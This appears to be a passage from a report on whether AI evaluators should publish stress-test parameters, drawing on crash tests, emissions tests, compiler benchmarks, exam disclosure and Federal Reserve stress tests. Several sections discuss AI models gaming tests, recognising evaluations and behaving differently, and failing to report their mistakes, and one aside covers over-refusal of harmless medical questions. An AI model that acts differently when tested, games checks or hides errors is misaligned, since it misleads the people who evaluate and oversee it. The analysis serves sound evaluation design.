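The test environment can also contain the answer, for example when a software project's history already includes the repair. Angulo and colleagues cite one study in which agents scored lower once they could no longer see later changes to the code they were supposed to fix. They also caution that most known examples involve agents partly because agents leave a record of their steps, which gives researchers much more to examine than a model's answer to a question.

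### What publishing the parameters would add

Most of this evidence comes from fully published tests. An evaluator who releases the scenario parameters but keeps the test items private would create different risks.

Publishing the stress conditions would hardly increase the risk that models memorise the test. A description such as "a fall of 15 °C over twelve hours, with a ten-hour outage" contains no demand figures to memorise. The exception is a test whose source data and failure operator are also public, because anyone can then rebuild the test items.

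The main danger is that a developer who knows a test's parameters can generate training data to fit them. The 30-point gain on LAION-C's distortions suggests how much this can raise a score. But results on ImageNet-C suggest that hiding only the exact numbers offers limited protection. Augmentation methods fitted that test with operations that only resembled its corruptions, and several did so by accident. A developer who reads that a test includes "cold spells with loss of temperature data" can generate a wide range of them and probably get much of the same benefit. Knowing the exact numbers helps most when the test is narrow, as when every cold spell ends at the same temperature, and widening the test is a better remedy for that than hiding the numbers.

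The risk that a model will recognise a published test and behave differently depends on what the test's parameters describe. Nothing would lead a forecasting model to behave differently in a test, so publishing the length of an outage doesn't create this risk. In a test of honesty, the parameters describe a scenario that a model may recognise. The evidence so far doesn't show how often this happens, but evaluators of behaviour have a stronger reason than evaluators of forecasts to keep their scenarios private until the test is over.

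Publishing the ImageNet-C corruptions also let researchers measure how closely training methods fitted them. Mintun and colleagues needed the original corruptions to calculate how closely each method resembled them, and to choose new, different ones. If the test had been secret and only its scores public, outsiders would have seen Patch Gaussian and AugMix tied at 49% and could not have found out that one of them improved robustness little beyond the test.

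## Precedents in software, driving, crash and computer tests

Several communities outside image recognition also publish their test conditions, and some have dealt with gaming of their tests for decades. Publication sometimes caused the gaming, sometimes helped outsiders notice it, and often did both.

### Named tests for language software

CheckList, a method from 2020 for testing language software, discloses almost everything about a test. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took from software engineering the practice of testing one behaviour at a time. They list capabilities a model should have, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and try to test each in three ways:

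- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers.
- An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as a place name, and checks that the model's output stays the same.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a complaint, for example, shouldn't make the model rate it as more positive.

The software generates test sentences in bulk by filling the slots in a template from word lists. For example, "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}" can become "I didn't love the food", and three lists of ten entries each would give 1,000 sentences. Ribeiro and colleagues released the software, along with all the tests in the paper.

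Named tests revealed differences that average scores had hidden. Two models of the time, BERT and RoBERTa, judged whether pairs of questions meant the same thing, with accuracies of 91.1% and 91.3%. Their failure rates on individual tests were far apart:

| What the model had to tell apart or match | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| "Is" and "used to be" | 61.8% | 96.8% |
| "Before" and "after" | 98.0% | 34.4% |
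| "Before becoming" and "after becoming" | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| A statement and its simple negation | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| "More optimistic" and "less pessimistic" | 69.4% | 100.0% |

In a user study, people who had CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. This is good evidence for publishing the categories and tools, but the study doesn't show how much the finished test items added.

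Publication also lets readers find weaknesses in the tests. BERT and RoBERTa failed 94.6% and 81.8% of the tests on plainly neutral sentences, such as "The company is Australian", while three commercial products failed at most 7.6%. But the two research models had learned from examples labelled only positive or negative. Ribeiro and colleagues counted an answer as neutral if the model gave a probability between one-third and two-thirds that the sentence was positive. The high failure rates may therefore reflect the missing neutral label more than misunderstanding of the sentences.

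A developer could easily game CheckList by filling its templates with new words and training on the results. The model might then pass the short sentences but still fail longer ones. Google's product failed 54.2% of short items like "The food is not poor" but every longer item like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." Because the templates are public, another tester can write a different template and check whether the improvement carries over.

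### Publishing a range and drawing the details later

Driving researchers often publish a range of conditions and let software choose the details of each test. Fremont and Yue (2018), in *Scenic*, introduced a programming language for this purpose. A Scenic program describes a probability distribution over traffic scenes, so a program of about 20 lines for bumper-to-bumper traffic can generate many different traffic jams. The same program always leaves some things fixed and others open:

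| Scenario | Set in the program | Drawn for each test |
|---|---|---|
| Bumper-to-bumper traffic | How likely each gap between cars is, and that the road has three lanes | The actual gaps and the location in the city |
| Two vehicles on a road | The models, a Volkswagen T2 and a Toyota Prius | Colours, positions and other details left unspecified |
| A badly parked car pulls out | The order of events, and named settings for speed and distance | Whatever the programmer leaves unspecified |

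The traffic jam comes from *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the two vehicles from *David vs. Goliath* (2025), and the parked car from *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020). In that program, the other car follows its lane until it is within a set distance of the car under test, then cuts in. The car under test follows its lane until something comes within a safety distance, then switches to avoiding a collision. An engineer can recognise each of these settings, as Zhao and colleagues ask of scenario parameters.

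The cold-spell test could work the same way. The evaluator would publish the ranges for temperature drops (5 to 25 °C) and outages (two hours to three days). It would draw 200 cases from these ranges when the test begins and release them with the scores.

Scenic's creators expected developers to train on scenarios. They used it to generate training images for a neural network that detects cars, and the network's performance improved. In this field, training on a published scenario is ordinary engineering as long as the scenario is broad. However, developers have no particular reason to prepare for cases the scenario leaves out, such as a car rolling backwards when the scenario covers only cars pulling out.

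Regulators have adopted a similar division. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, lists the kinds of situation to test, such as another vehicle cutting in. It leaves the specific parameters to the testing body, which must record them so that others can repeat the test.

These driving tests closely resemble forecasting tests, since both have measurable physical conditions that software can vary. They are less useful as a precedent for honesty tests, where a model may recognise the basic scenario whichever details the evaluator selects.

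### A crash test on the driver's side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crash-tests cars in the United States, published a much narrower condition. In its small overlap test, introduced in 2012, a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph with only the outer 25% of its front. The barrier was always on the driver's side. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers responded by changing the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned the top rating, "good".

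IIHS staff noticed that some of the extra structure was only on the left. In *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*, a spokesman said they saw this "frequently enough" to try moving the barrier to the other side. They chose seven small SUVs, all rated good on the driver's side:

| Passenger-side result | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| Good | Hyundai Tucson |
| Acceptable | Buick Encore, Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 |
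| Marginal | Nissan Rogue, Subaru Forester |
| Poor | Toyota RAV4 |

The crash pushed structure up to 13 inches farther into the RAV4's cabin on the passenger side than on the driver's side. With the bumper covers off, the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the left and right sides. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical but also had substantially more intrusion on the passenger side, so a visual inspection would not have revealed the difference.

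Some asymmetry is normal, because the supports for the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side. But IIHS also ran its older test, in which the barrier meets 40% of the front, on the passenger side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well enough for a good rating. Countries where drivers sit on the right run the 40% test on that side, whereas only IIHS ran the 25% test. The RAV4 was therefore strong on both sides in the 40% test, which testers somewhere ran on each side, but weak on the passenger side in the 25% test, which IIHS normally ran only on the left. This is strong evidence that the published test condition shaped the car's design, although it comes from one model.

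IIHS had partly invited this. Its research chief said it had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that meant improving more vehicles quickly, since many cars carry only a driver. Fixing that side first was sensible, as long as buyers didn't read the rating as covering both seats.

IIHS then published the missing condition as a separate test. The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017) reported the first passenger-side ratings and a new requirement that cars earn at least an acceptable passenger-side rating to win the institute's top award for 2018. The official test puts dummies in both front seats, according to The Day's *Passenger side protection added to IIHS safety qualifications*. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, had found that seat belts and airbags sometimes protected the driver poorly in passenger-side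 crashes. IIHS has combined the two sides into one rating since 2024, according to its *About our tests*.

Changing cars to suit the test also appears to have saved lives. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compared drivers in frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020. Compared with drivers of cars rated poor on the driver's side, drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die, and drivers of cars rated acceptable were 11% less likely. The researchers adjusted for vehicle type, weight and driver demographics, but other safety features in the better-rated cars could explain part of the difference. On the other hand, the crash records didn't identify small overlap crashes, where the benefit is probably larger. By 2023 nearly every vehicle IIHS tested was rated good on both sides, compared with about 10% on the driver's side when the programme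 began.

Publishing a single condition caused the one-sided designs, and IIHS exposed them by changing one parameter. AI testers can do the same by lengthening the sensor outage or moving it to another hour. But an AI model can learn a published test from its training data without anyone intending it, whereas a car gets stronger only where engineers strengthen it.

### Cars that recognised the emissions test

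European officials used to measure car emissions in a laboratory by running the car on rollers through a published schedule of speeds. Carmakers tuned their cars to the schedule. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official carbon dioxide figures with records from real driving and found that the gap between them widened greatly between 2001 and the mid-2010s.

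In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing a "defeat device", software that detected an emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. The software detected tests partly by the position of the steering wheel, since a car tested on rollers speeds up and slows down without being steered.

Publishing the speed schedule for laboratory emissions tests made it easier to tune a car to them, but secrecy wouldn't have defeated Volkswagen's software, which could still have detected a test from the motionless steering wheel. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring exhaust on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than in the laboratory. The European Union added road tests in 2017, with public limits on conditions such as temperature and route, though traffic varies from one drive to the next.

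The Volkswagen case is the closest precedent for evaluation awareness in AI models. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote code to detect tests, but a language model may learn to recognise them without anyone intending it to, so investigators may not find any code responsible. They can still compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, as road tests did for cars. For the invoice agent, that would mean auditing a sample of its real accounts for mistakes it failed to report.

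### A compiler tuned to one test program

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a consortium that includes competing computer companies, sells its processor tests as source code. The score therefore depends on both the hardware and the compiler, which turns the source code into instructions for the processor. SPEC's rules for the 2017 tests require a description of every condition that affects performance, because a result means little without that description (SPEC, 2020).

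A result that Dell obtained in March 2023, published by SPEC (2023), shows how detailed these disclosures can be. It lists the compiler's version and settings, the firmware and its settings, and even the part numbers of the memory modules. It also gives a "base" score of 42.8, for which all the programs are compiled with common settings, and a "peak" score of 43.9, which allows separate tuning for each program. SPEC doesn't publish a peak score on its website without the base score beside it. Under the same rule for ARC-AGI-3, Astra's 62.7% would have appeared wherever its 99.9% did.

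The Dell page now carries a warning because SPEC ruled that Intel's compiler had used prior knowledge of one test program's code and data to make that program run faster, a technique SPEC said had "narrow applicability". ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reported the ruling that February, and Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* later put the number of affected results above 2,600. SPEC left the affected results online with the warning and said it would publish no more results that used the technique.

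The effect on the overall score was modest because the program is one of ten, and SPEC combines them with a geometric mean:

$$S=\left(s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_{10}\right)^{1/10}$$

where $s_i$ is the score on program $i$. Doubling one program's score multiplies $S$ by $2^{1/10}$, a gain of about 7%. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* estimated that Intel gained a single-digit percentage. It compared two servers and found that the one with the newer processor and newer compiler was faster on nine programs but clearly slower on the tenth. The servers differed in other ways, so the estimate is rough, but nobody could have made it from the overall scores alone.

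In this case, transparency both invited gaming and exposed it, whereas Zhao and colleagues claim that it only exposes it. Intel's compiler could exploit the program's code and data because SPEC supplied them to testers. But every result also named its compiler, so SPEC could put a warning on the affected results, and ServeTheHome could check about a hundred pages and trace the warning to older compiler versions.

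However, the exposure was slow. Dell ran its test eleven months before the ruling became news, and by then Intel had already removed the technique from newer versions of its compiler. Dell disclosed everything SPEC's rules required, but this didn't reveal what the compiler did internally. An AI developer can likewise report every prompt, tool and token limit without revealing that it trained the model on items similar to those in the test.

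### A rule for telling tuning from improvement

SPEC (2026) released a new generation of the tests in May 2026 and retired the 2017 tests that November. The old rules required testers to make a credible claim that their methods would help other programs. The new rules ban "benchmark specials", which are methods tuned so narrowly to a SPEC program that they wouldn't reasonably apply to independent software, and explain how to identify them.

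A method counts as a special if, for example, it recognises the test program by name or relies on information that could only have come from the test. SPEC clears it if it speeds up part of at least one independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75%, based on the median of ten runs with the method on and the median of ten with it off. If the evidence meets both criteria or neither, SPEC considers less exact signs, such as whether the method helps a wide class of programs.

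The 1.75% threshold is lenient. A method that made a SPEC program 60% faster and one outside program 2% faster would normally pass, even though almost all of the speedup was on the SPEC program. SPEC reserves the right to review such cases.

But a large gain on one program doesn't prove gaming either. In unofficial runs in May 2026, ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* compared two versions of LLVM, a widely used compiler. With the newer version, one encryption program ran 63% faster on an Intel machine, 90% faster on AMD and 129% faster on Nvidia, while most of the other programs in its group barely changed. ServeTheHome couldn't identify the cause. A general improvement could produce this pattern as easily as an optimization aimed at that one program, so someone has to test the compiler on other software to tell which it is.

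AI evaluators could adopt this rule with a higher threshold. A developer whose new training method halves the error on published cold spells would have to show that it also reduces error on records from a utility outside the test. Mintun and colleagues applied a similar idea when they tested augmentation methods on ten new corruptions. The rule is harder to apply to AI because a developer may have to retrain a model to isolate the effect of one part of its training data, while engineers can switch off one compiler technique and run the program again.

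### Audited disclosure

SPEC's rules rely on testers' honesty, peer review and other people's ability to repeat the test, rather than on independent auditors. *Disclosure Requirements*, from the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which sets tests for database systems, covers a test called TPC-D. It requires a certified auditor to review each result and the company to file a full disclosure report before announcing it. Any member company can then challenge the result during a 60-day review. TPC's *Submission Checklist* still requires an independent auditor for the larger tests, but lets a panel of members check the simpler ones.

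The reports include both price and speed. One filed with TPC (1998) describes a Fujitsu system that handled 20,170.63 transactions per minute and cost $2,224,842.20, or $110.30 for each transaction per minute. It also names the auditor who checked the configuration and pricing. A company could still raise its score by buying more hardware, but readers would see how much the increase had cost. AI developers can also raise scores by spending more to let a model reason for longer, and ARC Prize's published costs let readers see that spending.

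A company can avoid the audit by publishing a result without filing it. In June 2020 Nvidia announced that its machines had run a TPC data-analysis test 37 times faster than the previous record. BigDATAwire's *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (2021) reports that about seven months later the council accused Nvidia of altering the test and failing to submit official results. Nvidia denied any wrongdoing and said it was working with the council to submit them. Because the specification was public, Nvidia could run its own version of the test, but the council could also check that version against the specification.

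## School examinations and bank stress tests: when revealing a test helps

When crash testers always hit the driver's side, some carmakers strengthened little else. If the testers had kept the side secret, carmakers might have strengthened both sides, or neither if the work cost too much to justify for a side that might not be tested. The economist Edward Lazear built a model that predicts which response a secret test will produce. Schools and bank regulators have faced the choice of whether to reveal their tests for decades, and in September 2026 the US Federal Reserve decided in favour of disclosure.

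### Lazear's model

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares examiners with police who can patrol only a few miles of a long road. If the police hide, a driver with little to gain from speeding slows down everywhere, but a driver in a great hurry risks speeding everywhere. If the police announce where they are, both drivers slow down there and speed on the rest of the road.

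The same reasoning applies to stress conditions. Suppose ten conditions matter to a Texas utility, such as a long thermometer outage or a sudden thaw, and an evaluator can test only four. A developer earns 10 for each tested condition that its forecaster passes, and the forecaster passes only if the developer has prepared it for that condition. If the evaluator announces the four, preparing for each of them is worth 10 and preparing for the other six is worth nothing. If the evaluator keeps the four secret, each of the ten has a 40% chance of being tested, so preparing for each is worth 4 on average.

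If preparation costs 3 per condition, secrecy leads the developer to prepare for all ten, and disclosure for only four. If it costs 6, secrecy leads to no preparation at all, while disclosure still leads to four. In general, with $n$ conditions, $m$ of them tested, a reward $R$ and a cost $c$, secrecy produces preparation for all $n$ conditions when

$$R\,\frac{m}{n} > c$$

and disclosure produces preparation for $m$ of them when $R > c$. Lazear concludes that examiners should announce the exact requirements to students who find learning costly and set a vaguer standard for abler ones.

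A benchmark usually has one set of rules for everyone. If some developers have a cost of 3 and the others 6, secrecy produces more preparation on average only when more than 40% of them have the lower cost. But the evaluator has another option, which is to announce a shortlist of six conditions and draw the four from it:

| What the evaluator announces | Average value of preparing for a condition that may appear | Conditions prepared at a cost of 3 | Conditions prepared at a cost of 6 |
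|---|---|---|---|
| Only that four of the ten will appear | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| A shortlist of six that includes the four | 6.7 | 6 | 6 |
| The four | 10 | 4 | 4 |

For developers with the higher cost, the shortlist is better than full secrecy or full disclosure. A shortlist of seven conditions would fail because preparing for each would then be worth only 5.7. The evaluator should choose the six most damaging conditions, since developers have no reason to prepare for the rest.

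### Where AI developers differ from Lazear's students

Lazear's students know what the subject covers, even if they don't know what will be on the test. An AI developer may never have thought of a thermometer that gets stuck at one reading, and if so can't prepare for it, however large the reward. Hiding the whole list of conditions therefore produces less preparation than the table suggests. The evaluator can avoid this by publishing all ten conditions and hiding only which four will count.

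The cost of preparation also depends on what the evaluator publishes. Suppose it publishes the code for generating all ten conditions but keeps secret which four it tests. If the code lowers the cost from 6 to 3, a developer that would have prepared for none will prepare for all ten, which is a better result than any in the last column of the table. Publishing the code for only the four tested conditions would lower the cost of preparing for those four and give developers no reason to prepare for the other six.

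Preparation for one condition often helps with others, as the image-augmentation methods did on ImageNet-C. Suppose a broad training method covers all ten conditions at a cost of 20. Under secrecy the developer will use it, because the expected reward is 40. If the evaluator announces the four tested conditions, the developer can prepare for each one separately instead. This would cost 12 in total at 3 per condition, so the developer would prepare narrowly, but at 6 per condition it would cost 24 and the broad method would still be the better choice. Disclosure therefore does the most harm when narrow preparation costs little, which is common in machine learning once a developer has the generator.

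A forecaster that has memorised the test answers has learned nothing, unlike a student who has learned only the tested material. Lazear's argument therefore supports announcing conditions before a test, but not releasing the test items themselves.

Customers may also reward preparation. Suppose handling a condition earns a developer 3 in extra sales, whether or not the evaluator tests it. Under secrecy, preparing for each possible condition is then worth 7 instead of 4. That exceeds even the higher cost of 6, so the developer prepares for all ten. Under disclosure, preparing for each of the six untested conditions is worth only 3, so a developer with a cost of 6 ignores them. Secrecy therefore works better where customers can observe failures themselves, as a utility can with a demand forecast.

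The most important difference is that a test in Lazear's model exists to make people prepare, while most AI evaluations exist to tell someone how good a system is. A developer that prepares only for the four announced conditions will score 100% with a forecaster that handles just four of the ten. If the conditions are secret, the score matches what the forecaster can do, whether it handles all ten or none. An evaluator who announces the conditions can still report the result honestly, but only by saying that it covers those four.

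### Examinations that publish their questions afterwards

New York's 1979 "truth-in-testing" law required the companies behind admissions tests such as the SAT to file the scored questions, the accepted answers and the rules for converting answers into scores with the state. Students could request the questions, the answers and their own answer sheets after receiving their results.

Because of this timing, the law didn't weaken the incentive in Lazear's model. A student who has seen last spring's paper knows what kind of question to expect but not which questions will come up in the autumn. The companies had to write more questions, because they could no longer reuse a paper that students had seen. They could still keep unscored questions secret, including those they repeated from one paper to the next to compare the papers' difficulty. AI evaluators who replace their tests need similar repeated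 questions. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether scores rose because the models improved or because the test got easier.

In *Test Disclosure and Retest Performance on the SAT* (1984), Lawrence Stricker compared the retest scores of students who had access to the disclosed material from their first attempt with the scores of students who did not. Access made no appreciable difference. Stricker was a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, which ran the SAT. The service had opposed disclosure laws, so it had no obvious interest in this result.

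The study is good evidence that people gain little from seeing one old exam paper before they take a new one, but much weaker evidence about AI developers. A student might spend a few evenings on the old questions, while a developer can train a model on every past question and on thousands of generated variants. The questions may also appear in so many other places in language models' training data that it would be hard to find a comparison group of models without access to them. The study supports releasing used AI test questions only if the next test contains new ones and the developer can't generate close copies of the new ones.

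### The scenario and the loss model

Every year, the Federal Reserve tests whether large US banks could keep lending through a severe recession. The 2026 test applied to 32 banks. In its scenario, unemployment rose by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fell by about 30%, and commercial property prices fell by 39% (Federal Reserve, 2026).

The scenario says nothing about how much a particular bank would lose. For that, the Fed has a system of 21 component models, which the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes. They take the scenario and each bank's data and project its revenue, losses and capital over nine quarters. One component might estimate, for example, what share of a bank's credit-card customers would stop paying at 10% unemployment. These loss models matter to banks because the results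 feed into a requirement called the stress capital buffer:

$$\text{buffer}=\max\{2.5\%,\ (k_0-k_{\min})+d\}$$

Here $k_0$ is the bank's starting capital ratio, which is its common equity as a share of its risk-weighted assets. $k_{\min}$ is the lowest ratio in the projection, and $d$ is a year of planned dividends as a share of the same assets. Suppose a bank has $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, a starting ratio of 12%, a lowest ratio of 9% and dividends of 0.5%. Its buffer is 3.5%, or $35 billion. If the bank reduces its projected losses by $5 billion, the buffer falls to $30 billion, ignoring taxes.

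Banks have long known the scenario before the test. The Fed released it by 15 February, along with the paths of 28 variables such as unemployment and house prices. But the main part of the test applied to each bank's balance sheet on the previous 31 December, so a bank couldn't change that part of its result by selling its riskiest loans after reading the scenario. The LLM Olympiad proposal also fixes what will be tested before revealing the test.

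The Fed disclosed much less about the loss models. It had published their general structure and main variables since 2019, but not the full equations. A loss model is harder to disclose safely than a scenario because much of it stays in use from one year to the next. Suppose the model projects a 3% loss on a type of loan when a bank's own analysts expect 5%. If the bank knows this, it can put $10 billion into those loans before the next test, and the Fed will project $300 million of losses instead of the $500 million the bank expects.

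### What a secret loss model does to lending

Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams analysed this problem in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023). In their theory, revealing the model leads banks to game the test by investing in assets that it rates too favourably. Keeping the model secret may instead lead banks to avoid socially useful investments for fear that it will rate them too harshly.

Revealing the model used in a stress test can lead a bank to make more useful loans, but also more harmful ones. Suppose a bank earns 2 from a useful loan but loses 10 if the loan causes it to fail the test, and the regulator's model wrongly rejects 30% of such loans. If the model is secret, the expected penalty is 3, more than the loan earns, so the bank makes none of these loans. If the model is public, the bank makes the 70% that will pass. It also makes harmful loans that the model wrongly approves,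 if they are profitable.

The regulator can keep the model secret and still restore lending by making the test easier. If the model wrongly rejected only 10% of useful loans, the expected penalty would fall to 1 and the bank would make all the useful loans. But an easier test also approves more harmful loans. Leitner and Williams show that some disclosure can still be optimal, for instance if banks have a strong appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls are not too harmful. The paper is theoretical, so it identifies the circumstances that matter but doesn't measure how large either effect is at real banks.

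A problem similar to the one in lending can occur in AI safety tests. A developer that doesn't know how a secret test distinguishes medical questions from dangerous ones may train its model to refuse both. Publishing the hazard categories with some borderline examples, as MLCommons does in part, reduces this risk. Scoring the model on whether it answers harmless questions also helps.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

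A US regulator had already tried a fully published stress test. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them. In the 2000s, their regulator set part of their capital requirement using a model it had published in a regulation. The government took control of both companies in September 2008, during the collapse in house prices.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen examined the model's predictions for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. They found two main faults. The regulator had left the equations and their parameters unchanged the whole time the rule was in force, even as the mortgage market changed. It had also assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Each fault led the test to understate mortgage losses and therefore the capital the companies needed.

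The case is strong evidence against static tests, but weaker evidence against publication. An unpublished model that nobody updated would have made the same errors. Publication probably contributed by slowing updates, because changing a regulation requires a formal process with public comment. However, the analysis doesn't show that the two companies exploited the published equations, and an outsider who read them in 2005 could have pointed out that they were out of date, although publication didn't oblige anyone to fix them.

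### The Federal Reserve changes course

In December 2024 bank trade associations sued the Federal Reserve, arguing that its stress test was opaque and that it should publish its draft models and scenarios for public comment. The Fed announced the same month that it would make the test more transparent, and in October 2025 it published a detailed proposal.

*Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, a staff memo by Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), sets out the Fed's plan to disclose more about its bank stress tests. The Fed would publish the equations, variables and coefficients of every loss model, along with the assumptions, known limitations and alternatives its staff had considered. It would release a draft scenario around 15 October each year, take comments for at least 30 days and settle the final version by 15 February. It would also move the balance-sheet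 date from 31 December to 30 September. The staff gave the comment period as the reason for this change, which also keeps the date before the draft scenario's release.

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, defended the plan mainly as a matter of fairness. In the Federal Reserve (2025) announcement, she said that regulated companies should have clear rules and that capital requirements should not be "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny." She also acknowledged that the Fed had made the commitment to try to avoid litigation. Another governor, Stephen Miran, argued that public comment would check the test itself, as American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* reported. The staff expected this to produce better models and fewer surprises for banks, which could then plan their lending with more confidence.

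Governor Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, opposed the plan. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Barr (2025) argued that banks already knew a good deal about the test and that full disclosure would be "the equivalent of handing out the questions to the test in advance." His main example was "macro hedges," a type of insurance that some banks bought in the late 2010s and that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But the contracts were short-term, and renewing them as a real recession approached would have become prohibitively expensive.

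The hedges show that banks will exploit a stress test, but they don't show that publishing the loss models would make this much worse. Banks bought the hedges while the full equations were secret. They only needed to know that the test would include a deep recession, which anyone could have predicted from earlier tests, so hiding the equations gave no protection against this form of gaming. Publishing them would help banks with subtler methods, such as finding loans whose risk the models underestimate.

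Barr (2025) added several objections in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that have less to do with cheating. Banks, he argued, will complain about features of the models that raise their requirements and keep quiet about those that understate risk, so a regulator who answers every complaint will gradually weaken the test. Banks may also stop investing in their own ways of measuring risk and rely on the Fed's, which would leave the whole system with the same blind spots. In their memo, the staff conceded this last danger, calling it a "model monoculture," and also conceded that public comment could delay changes while risks build up.

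Barr and the staff also disagreed about how the proposal's changes to the models would immediately affect capital. Barr calculated that the new credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The staff expected no material change in overall requirements, because a new revenue model would largely offset the others. Barr doubted that the offset would last, since the revenue model would rely on banks' own estimates. This dispute is about the models' content rather than their publication, but outsiders could hardly have joined it without the disclosed details.

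### The 2026 test and the final rule

The Fed finalised the 2026 scenario on 4 February, and it was very similar to the October draft. The Fed was still receiving comments on the loss models because it had extended that deadline to 21 February, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026). The Board therefore voted to keep each bank's existing capital buffer until 2027. Bowman said the delay would let the Fed correct any deficiencies the comments revealed. Governor Lisa Cook called the delay necessary to preserve the programme's credibility, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*.

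Barr (2026) dissented again, arguing in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* that the frozen buffers were the stagnation he had predicted, because they no longer reflected the banks' current risks. He is right that the delay left the buffers out of date. But a one-year pause while a regulator introduces a new procedure is weak evidence that the procedure will prevent model updates in later years.

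All 32 banks passed the Fed's stress test in June. Their combined capital fell by 1.6 percentage points in the test, which *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reported as the smallest fall since the Fed reformed the test in 2020. The Federal Reserve (2026) attributed the result to higher interest income, which more than made up for larger loan losses. The result isn't evidence of gaming, because the Fed had generally kept the 2025 models, with limited adjustments, and the banks had little to gain from a test that couldn't change their capital requirements.

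A final rule followed on 30 September 2026, when the Federal Reserve (2026) completed the changes. The Board approved them by six votes to one, according to Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Barr voted against, saying that the rule would significantly weaken the test. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report, gives the main provisions:

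- The Fed will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on any material changes to the models.
- The rule sets the models for the 2027 test.
- From 2028, the Fed will average the results of a bank's two most recent tests. By then, both will come from models that have been through public comment.
- Banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks each year instead of one, and the larger loss will count.

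The Fed expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their total. *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026) reported that two provisions of the final framework came from public comments. It will take several tests that affect banks' capital to show more clearly whether banks learn to exploit the published models.

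### What carries over to AI tests

AI evaluators could easily copy the requirement to count the larger of two losses. A bank gains little by arranging its trades to survive one shock if the other shock then does more damage. An evaluator could publish two versions of the Texas cold spell, one settling at −10 °C and one at 0 °C, and report the larger error. A forecaster that always predicts −10 °C would then score badly because of its error on the 0 °C version.

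AI evaluators could also borrow the Fed's rule for deciding which changes need public comment. The proposal defined a change to the models as material if it could move any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average by at least 0.1. The Fed can make smaller changes without waiting for comment and report them afterwards. Similarly, a benchmark's maintainers could correct a few wrong answers immediately and consult developers and users only about changes that would noticeably affect scores. The Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Tests 2026* page lists the proposed and final scenario files side by side, so readers can see what changed after the comments.

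Barr's warning about one-sided comments applies almost unchanged to AI benchmarks. Imagine a benchmark of 100 questions on which a model should score 60. The scorer wrongly rejects five good answers and wrongly accepts five bad ones, so the published score is also 60. If the developer reports only the five wrongly rejected answers, the corrected score will be 65, and fixing real mistakes will have made the result less accurate. Evaluators who invite comments therefore need reviewers, such as rival developers or customers, who look for undeserved passes.

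A bank stress test uses a loss model to estimate how a bank would fare in a recession, so its result is only as good as the model's equations. An AI evaluator can run the system and observe what it does, which removes much of the need for a loss model. But some of the same danger remains when evaluators use a formula or another AI model to decide which answers are right, such as the curve that converts temperature into Texas demand. A developer who has the curve can train a forecaster to reproduce its errors, and would score better than a rival whose forecasts were closer to demand in a real cold spell. Evaluators can let independent reviewers inspect such a component before the test and release it to everyone afterwards.

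Bowman's fairness argument depends on how a test is used. A bank has to hold billions of dollars because of its result, so it has a strong claim to know how the Fed calculated it. A developer whose model does badly on a voluntary leaderboard has a weaker claim, but it would become much stronger if a government used the same score to decide whether the model could be sold. Barr also links disclosure to a test's use, but he would keep the Fed's models and scenarios unpublished so that it could change them freely. He would stop using stress tests to set capital requirements and raise the ordinary requirements to compensate, though he concedes that requirements would then fit each bank's risks less closely. An AI regulator could similarly publish the test it uses for approval and keep a separate, changing test secret to find new problems.

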